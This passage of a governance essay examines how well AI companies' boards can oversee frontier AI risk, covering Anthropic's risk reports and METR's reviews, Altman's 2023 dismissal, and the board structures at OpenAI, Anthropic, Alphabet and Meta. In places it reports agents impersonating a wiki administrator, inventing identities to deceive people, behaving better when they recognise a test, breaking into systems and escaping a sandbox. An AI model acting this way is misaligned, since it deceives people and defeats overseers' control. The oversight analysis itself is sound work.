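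Employees may not have the full picture either, since different teams do different parts of the work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models sabotaging its work was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the unredacted report, sent written questions and interviewed staff. Its questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether some training methods made it harder to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Even if the chief executive had passed on everything staff said, the board would presumably have heard the same muddled account.

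Companies also sometimes keep bad news to themselves. Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work on tasks together, and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI announced this in September 2026 but seems to have known about it for months. If its directors did not know during those months, they lacked information that a more trusting chief executive, or a direct channel to staff, could have given them.

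### Why the researchers cannot be sure either

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the models' behaviour in general or only their scores.

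A model may also recognize a test and behave better during it, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its *Risk Report*. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI agents invented human identities to deceive real people. The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but also stated more often that they were in a test. The newer models may be better behaved or just better at spotting tests. A director who saw only the lower attack rate would think the problem was shrinking, but even the researchers cannot be sure that it is.

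Tests also become useless once models pass nearly all of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research. Anthropic still rated that risk as low, but less confidently than before.

AI now does a growing share of the research, so fewer people know firsthand what happened. Calvin's list includes the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, which Amodei described as ordinary business. A director of the frozen-food company could, with luck, find the person who switches off the alarm, but when an AI agent has done the work, there may be only a log that nobody has read.

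Frontier AI research can produce more records than a director could read. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests, and it disclosed three incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years.

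The wider search found nothing else as serious, so Anthropic probably knows what happened. But this depends on one of its own AI models having read the logs correctly, and the directors would have to trust the model too.

### Capabilities change between board meetings

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

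At that pace, the time horizon grows by about 78% between one quarterly board meeting and the next, and tenfold in a year. A director with detailed knowledge of what the company's models could do a year ago knows little about what they can do now. The older trend, which METR (2026) put at a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, would have given directors more time, since it amounts to growth of a little over threefold a year.

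Specialists have trouble keeping up too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR, where she now works, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

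The estimates are also imprecise. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's limit could have been less than a working day or more than a working week. Better estimates are hard to get because timing two skilled people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

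*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make a model's time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Directors can therefore rely more on METR's figures for how fast capabilities are growing than on its figure for any one model.

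Time horizons may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the chart implied ten hours, the internal figures would be about 18 and 15 minutes. Real work is messier than METR's tasks and success is harder to check, so both sets of figures could be right. But a director who had seen only the chart would have a very different idea of what the company's models can do from one who had seen only the internal data.

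### What METR could and could not settle

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026 argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. It reasoned that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that even if it did, Anthropic's safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

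Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

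The reviewers had Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. The examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Seeing the full report was enough to reveal this hidden knowledge.

The full report did not settle whether the models were misaligned, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Even a completely open chief executive could not have answered that question, because her researchers relied on the same methods.

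Conclusions based on the models' limits also go out of date quickly. The *Risk Report* described models as they stood on 15 July, and METR's review appeared on 20 October. At METR's estimated rate, time horizons would have grown by about 85% between those dates.

Skilled outsiders are also good at finding faults in the evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate research, it found that a staff survey didn't prove much because it had too few respondents and its set of answers was too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

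In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on the same subject, with much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept from the public had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

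### How a director's position compares

METR described its October review as "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers worked only from the internal report. An outside director has some advantages over them and some serious disadvantages:

| | METR, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 | Outside director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Specialists in testing AI | Specialists in testing AI | Often a career in another field |
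| Material | Internal risk report | Private risk report and extensive other non-public data | What management sends, plus whatever the director asks for |
| Company's control over publication | Could veto the review | Could redact non-public information | Board discussions are confidential anyway |
| Power over the company | None | None | A vote on who runs it |

Outside directors' biggest problem is lack of time. Before Walker's recommendations, outside directors of major British banks typically spent about 25 days a year on all bank business. At three minutes a page, reading the *Risk Report* once would take more than nine hours. A conscientious director could manage that, but would not have time for the follow-up that METR does. In a March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public did not and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

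Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that outside evaluators are much of a check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Hwang and Kim found that ties of this kind made boards more lenient, though METR was willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer. Amodei promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, but Anthropic can withdraw it at any time. Because evaluators have the expertise and directors have the authority, both are more useful if directors hear from evaluators directly, not through management.

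### What profit forecasts would miss

Duchin and colleagues' index of information cost relies on analysts' earnings forecasts, so it could not have rated Anthropic before the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Many analysts have followed Google's parent company, Alphabet, for years, but they mostly forecast its sales of advertising and computing services. The index could therefore class Alphabet as easy to learn about, whatever its AI researchers were doing.

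A newly listed AI company might score as hard to learn about only because its sales are growing unpredictably. Disagreement about next quarter's sales has little to do with whether anyone understands the company's models. Anthropic's missing bioweapons filters went unnoticed inside the company for eleven months, so they could hardly have affected a forecast.

A more direct measure would be how far a skilled outsider's view changes after seeing the private evidence. Brinsa (2026) gives an example in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with a speedup of 1.97, but also with one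 of 1.3.

This measure would capture only hidden knowledge. Where nobody knows the answer, an outsider who saw all the private evidence would be as unsure as the researchers, and the measure could make the company look easy to understand when it isn't.

### What a director can still find out

Many of the facts that a board needs are simple, such as whether the company tested the model before employees started using it, who signed off, and which safeguards are off today and since when. A retired banker can ask about these as well as an AI researcher can, and such questions might have uncovered the missing filters months earlier. The fourth security incident came to light because an outside body was due to receive the transcripts. A director might also have exposed it by asking whether the first search had covered all of them.

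Anthropic and METR could not be sure whether the July models had crossed a safety threshold, though the question sounds simple. Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated research in the same *Risk Report*. A director should therefore ask who changed the threshold and why, and whether the models would have crossed the old one.

AI companies also publish more about their safety problems than companies in most industries do. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers several embarrassing disclosures, including unrestricted agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a training run for a production model that directly trained it on misaligned behaviour. These disclosures give directors specific incidents to ask about, which Boeing's directors rarely had. But the company still chooses what to include, and the public version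 leaves out some examples.

Directors can also question AI models. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. A model can read 186 pages in minutes, compare them with earlier reports and list the claims that lack evidence. It is less reliable on questions of judgement. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than people in METR's tests at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. However, it rated the work of some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

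Directors who ask Claude whether Claude is dangerous are also relying on the system they are trying to assess. A model from another developer would avoid this problem, but the company would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential research.

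## How do AI companies' boards combine independence and knowledge?

Frontier AI companies have tried different ways of putting people who are both independent and knowledgeable in charge of safety. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation with AI specialists on its board. This arrangement stems in large part from the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive and most of them lost their own seats within days. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta answer to ordinary corporate boards, and the founders of those companies hold most of the shareholder votes.

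### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the commercial company it later set up. In November 2023 that board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were insiders. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

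On 17 November the three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

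Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, and that CEO Sam Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures several times, so they could not tell how well the procedures worked.

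According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. The outside directors heard of another lapse, a Microsoft test in India without the joint board's approval, when an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting.

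Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board in the deal that brought Altman back, replied to Toner in *The Economist*. They pointed out that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why nobody thought to tell the board about it, but it does not address the complaint about safety procedures.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the previous directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

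This finding is compatible with Toner's account, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety. But Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, got their board seats through the settlement, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified before trial in *Musk v. Altman* that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it only to the three outside directors because he feared Altman would make the matter disappear. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Until three directors left earlier in 2023, the four who voted to dismiss Altman would have been a minority on a board of nine.

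Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the people involved. An insider who bypasses the chief executive can give directors hearsay as well as facts.

### Whether fear or power explains it

OpenAI's experience partly fits Adams and Ferreira's theory, in which a chief executive keeps information from directors who might overrule her. Altman's critics say he told the outside directors less than he knew, and those directors eventually tried to remove him.

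But by Sutskever's account, the board was friendlier to Altman in 2022, when it learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. The theory also assumes that a chief executive can withhold information but not misstate it. If Altman did misstate the GPT-4 approvals, a friendlier board might not have helped, but asking for the paperwork did.

Sutskever's behaviour better fits Raheja's model, in which an insider tells the outside directors what is wrong once they have the power to act on it. OpenAI's board got more information from an insider as it became less friendly to the chief executive.

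Neither theory explains Altman's return to OpenAI. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a board that takes over a decision keeps control of it. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Hermalin and Weisbach's 1998 model, in which a successful chief executive gains bargaining power over who sits on the board, describes Altman's return better.

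If Altman expected that the directors could not keep him dismissed, he had little reason to fear them, and the theory implies that he should have told them more. Perhaps he saw little value in their advice. His critics' account is disputed, so the episode is weak evidence that independence itself makes chief executives secretive. It is better evidence that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can be much weaker than it seems.

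### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors, under an agreement with California's attorney general.

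The agreement also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

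A group of employees assesses each model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision on whether it is safe enough to release. The committee therefore depends on the company for much of its evidence, and it has to be willing to reverse a decision management has already made.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. A director who accepted Altman's explanation at a company meeting is unlikely to reject it at a foundation meeting. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but worries that directors on both boards will be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

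Two specialists are exceptions. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board but can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on preventing misalignment, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

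Observers hear what the company's directors hear but cannot vote with them. These two observers still have power because they have votes at the foundation, which appoints the directors, and serve on the committee that can stop a release. So executives who fear interference have as much reason to be guarded with them as with a voting director.

Christiano is about as close as a company could get to a director who is both expert and independent-minded. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He writes that his joining the board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

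He has past ties to OpenAI, but he left in 2021, long enough ago to pass the New York Stock Exchange's independence test for former employees. After that long away, his knowledge of the company is out of date, though his knowledge of the field is current.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice within months. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI said it made the move to ensure the technology's safety. The second pause, covered in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to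 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

These reports describe the pauses as OpenAI's decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether Altman made it alone or the committee insisted on it. If management stopped training voluntarily, that is a sign of caution, but it is not evidence that the directors could stop managers who wanted to continue.

The committee's most explicit power is over releases, but both pauses concerned models in training, and a model that escapes its sandbox can do harm long before anyone proposes releasing it. The committee could presumably demand a pause by requiring a change in safety procedures. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee's proceedings were confidential, and declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

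Without revealing its research, OpenAI could publish when the committee first heard of each incident, who reported it, and whether training had already stopped. Boeing's board papers were revealing because they contained this kind of information.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before going public in November, describes a board elected by two groups. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes in those elections, so the founders can choose all three.

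The trust's majority depends on its seats being filled. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as they stood in early October:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, who are siblings;
- Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected;
- Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust elected, by loops' reckoning;
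- one vacant trust seat, which Jay Kreps had left in May.

Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. If the three trust-elected directors had disagreed with the other three, Dario Amodei could have decided the outcome, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

With two insiders, the board avoids relying on one person for all its information about the company. Earlier research suggests that a second insider is most useful if her career does not depend on the chief executive. Daniela Amodei is a founder with a large stake, so she may be freer to disagree than most executives, but she is also the chief executive's sister.

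According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about testing a dangerous product before selling it. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so the committee needs someone else to tell it whether a test is any good.

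KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally reserves nomination decisions for independent directors but exempts companies controlled by a single holder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption, which allows Amodei to take part, because an independent trust has the power to elect most of its board.

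It is also unclear whether the board or management would decide if a dangerous release goes ahead. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to leave such a decision to the directors.

### What the trustees know

Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it set up the trust because the legal form of a public benefit corporation permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to the public.

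The trust now has four members and one vacancy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists their backgrounds:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine heads a national security research institute;
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

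Anthropic's filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. One of its original members, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the US government and now helps oversee OpenAI, which suggests that people with his qualifications are scarce.

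The trustees also have limited information. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain key actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring most of the company's shares. This notice helps with a single large event, but a model that misbehaves during internal use might never trigger it.

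*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they advise leadership on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. This creates some of the conflict in Adams and Ferreira's model, since the trustees whose advice the chief executive wants can also replace the directors who oversee him. He has less to fear from trustees than from a board that can overrule him directly, so he may be more candid with them.

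Existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Anthropic says they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", and Zinner adds that they must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Anthropic's president therefore hears about candidates before they join the body that is supposed to be independent of her.

In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. Listing rules restrict moves from executive to independent director but not the reverse, even though the hope of a job could lead a trustee to go easy on the company. One departure does not show that this happens, and Anthropic could reasonably want someone it already knew.

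Mowshowitz reads the filing as also allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own special class of voting shares, agree. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust and that the details were secret. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse the board's decision in 2023, while Anthropic's could do something similar with a vote.

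### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside board with power over its research. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never named its members. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. In 2019 Google set up a council of outside advisers on AI, then dissolved it nine days later after employees objected to one member.

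Alphabet's outside directors oversee DeepMind along with search, advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. News of a problem at DeepMind has to pass from the researchers to the laboratory's head and then to Alphabet's management before it reaches the directors, and people can leave something out at each step. Some directors are well qualified to ask about such problems, including John Hennessy, the chairman in 2025, who is a distinguished computer scientist. But the audit committee, which handles risk, has many other duties. In 2024 the board opposed a shareholder proposal to write oversight of AI into that committee's charter, and the proposal failed.

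Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes and sit on the board. Google owns 13.4% of its competitor Anthropic, but Zinner reports that those shares carry no votes on general matters.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds about 60% of the votes. His outside directors can pass every test of independence, but he can replace them, and they cannot dismiss him against his will. The friendly board theory implies that he has little reason to hide anything from them, so they may be well informed, but they have little power to act on what they learn.

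| Company | Who elects most directors | Outsiders who oversee AI risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Foundation's safety committee, including AI specialists | Many directors sit on both boards |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Two directors from other fields | Few outside specialists, and founders may be able to overrule the trust |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Audit committee | AI competes with many other subjects |
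| Meta | Zuckerberg | Audit and risk committee | Directors cannot remove the chief executive |

### What the friendly board theory implies

Under the theory, a friendly board is best for shareholders when the chief executive values control highly and the directors rarely learn the company's circumstances on their own. Frontier AI companies seem to meet both conditions. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, yet they have kept a share that carries votes but no money. They may want control for the mission rather than for themselves, but the distinction doesn't matter in the model, because a chief executive loses something either way when the board takes over.

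The model does not include harm to people outside the company. In the cold store example, the friendly board served those people better only if the independent board learned the facts on its own less than half the time.

Adding independent directors may make an AI company's oversight worse unless the company also gives them audits, outside evaluators or a direct channel to staff. A company that says it needs a friendly board because its research is hard to understand should first have to explain why it cannot make that research easier to follow.

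The cold store example assumes that directors without the facts leave the decision to the chief executive, which would be a poor rule for releasing AI models. In a made-up example, a company wants to release 20 models, one of which would do $50 billion of harm, and no test can identify which one. Holding models back until the tests improve costs the company $1 billion per model.

Waiting would cost $20 billion in total and prevent $50 billion of harm, so the public would want the company to wait. But if the company had to pay for only $5 billion of that harm, its shareholders would rather go ahead with all twenty releases. A board that serves shareholders would be right, on their terms, to let management proceed, even if it knew everything the researchers knew. This is why the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release, even when nobody knows whether it is safe, matters more than how well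 informed the company's directors are.

By the logic of Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive may share less with directors who have a public mission, because their aims are further from the chief executive's own. A director who wants to slow development can offer little advice to an executive who wants to know how to speed it up safely.

A chief executive who shares the mission should be more open, and Anthropic's founders say they share it, but they also face competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as meaning that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. A director could share all of the founders' worries about AI and still disagree with them about whether Anthropic should stop before its rivals do.

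The power to block a release may partly make up for a board's limited knowledge of the firm. In Gregor and Michaeli's model, a cautious board gets better evidence because management needs its approval. This works only for decisions that need board approval, so the gains would be greatest if directors also had to approve extensive internal use of a new model.

### What the law asks of directors

California has gone furthest in requiring AI companies to inform their directors. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, and at least once a quarter they must tell officers and directors about the reports and what they did in response. They do not have to share a report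 with a director or officer accused in it.

This channel would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2022, who heard about the Indian test by chance. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices a problem does not qualify. The law also requires companies to deliver the reports but does not specify what directors must do with them.

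The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has also prompted advice to boards, such as *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) from the accounting firm EY, but this advice does not bind directors.

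OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, so their directors, like Boeing's, must make a good-faith effort to oversee critical risks. Courts rarely find that directors have breached this duty. A public benefit corporation's directors must also balance profit against the public purpose, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. People injured by an AI system cannot sue the directors for getting the balance wrong.

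### Insiders, specialists or regulators

Anthropic illustrates the case for expert insiders on a board. KSL quotes the company's description of its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They understand the research, and their votes protect the company from investors who would trade safety for faster growth. Harris and Raviv's model also predicts insider control at companies where insiders hold most of the important information. But the founders run the business the board is supposed to check, so their expertise cannot replace scrutiny by others.

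OpenAI's appointments of Kolter and Christiano reflect a different view, that safety oversight needs independent specialists. Such specialists can tell a weak safety test from a strong one without management's help. Research on industry experts raises the worry that they will share the field's assumptions. Christiano does not share the industry's confidence, but he is one member of one committee, and he asks the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

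Drawing on their time on OpenAI's board, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure to make profits, and that governments had to regulate them. Christiano also thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination, although he believes developers can do a lot on their own.

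Regulation would address the weakness that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The employees' threat to leave worked because they could continue their work at Microsoft. If every developer had to meet the same safety requirements, employees and investors would gain less by leaving a company whose directors enforced them.

Regulators also need people who understand the research, and they compete for those people with companies that pay far more. Regulators can therefore depend on a company's knowledge as heavily as its outside directors do. The FAA, for example, had long let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its planes.
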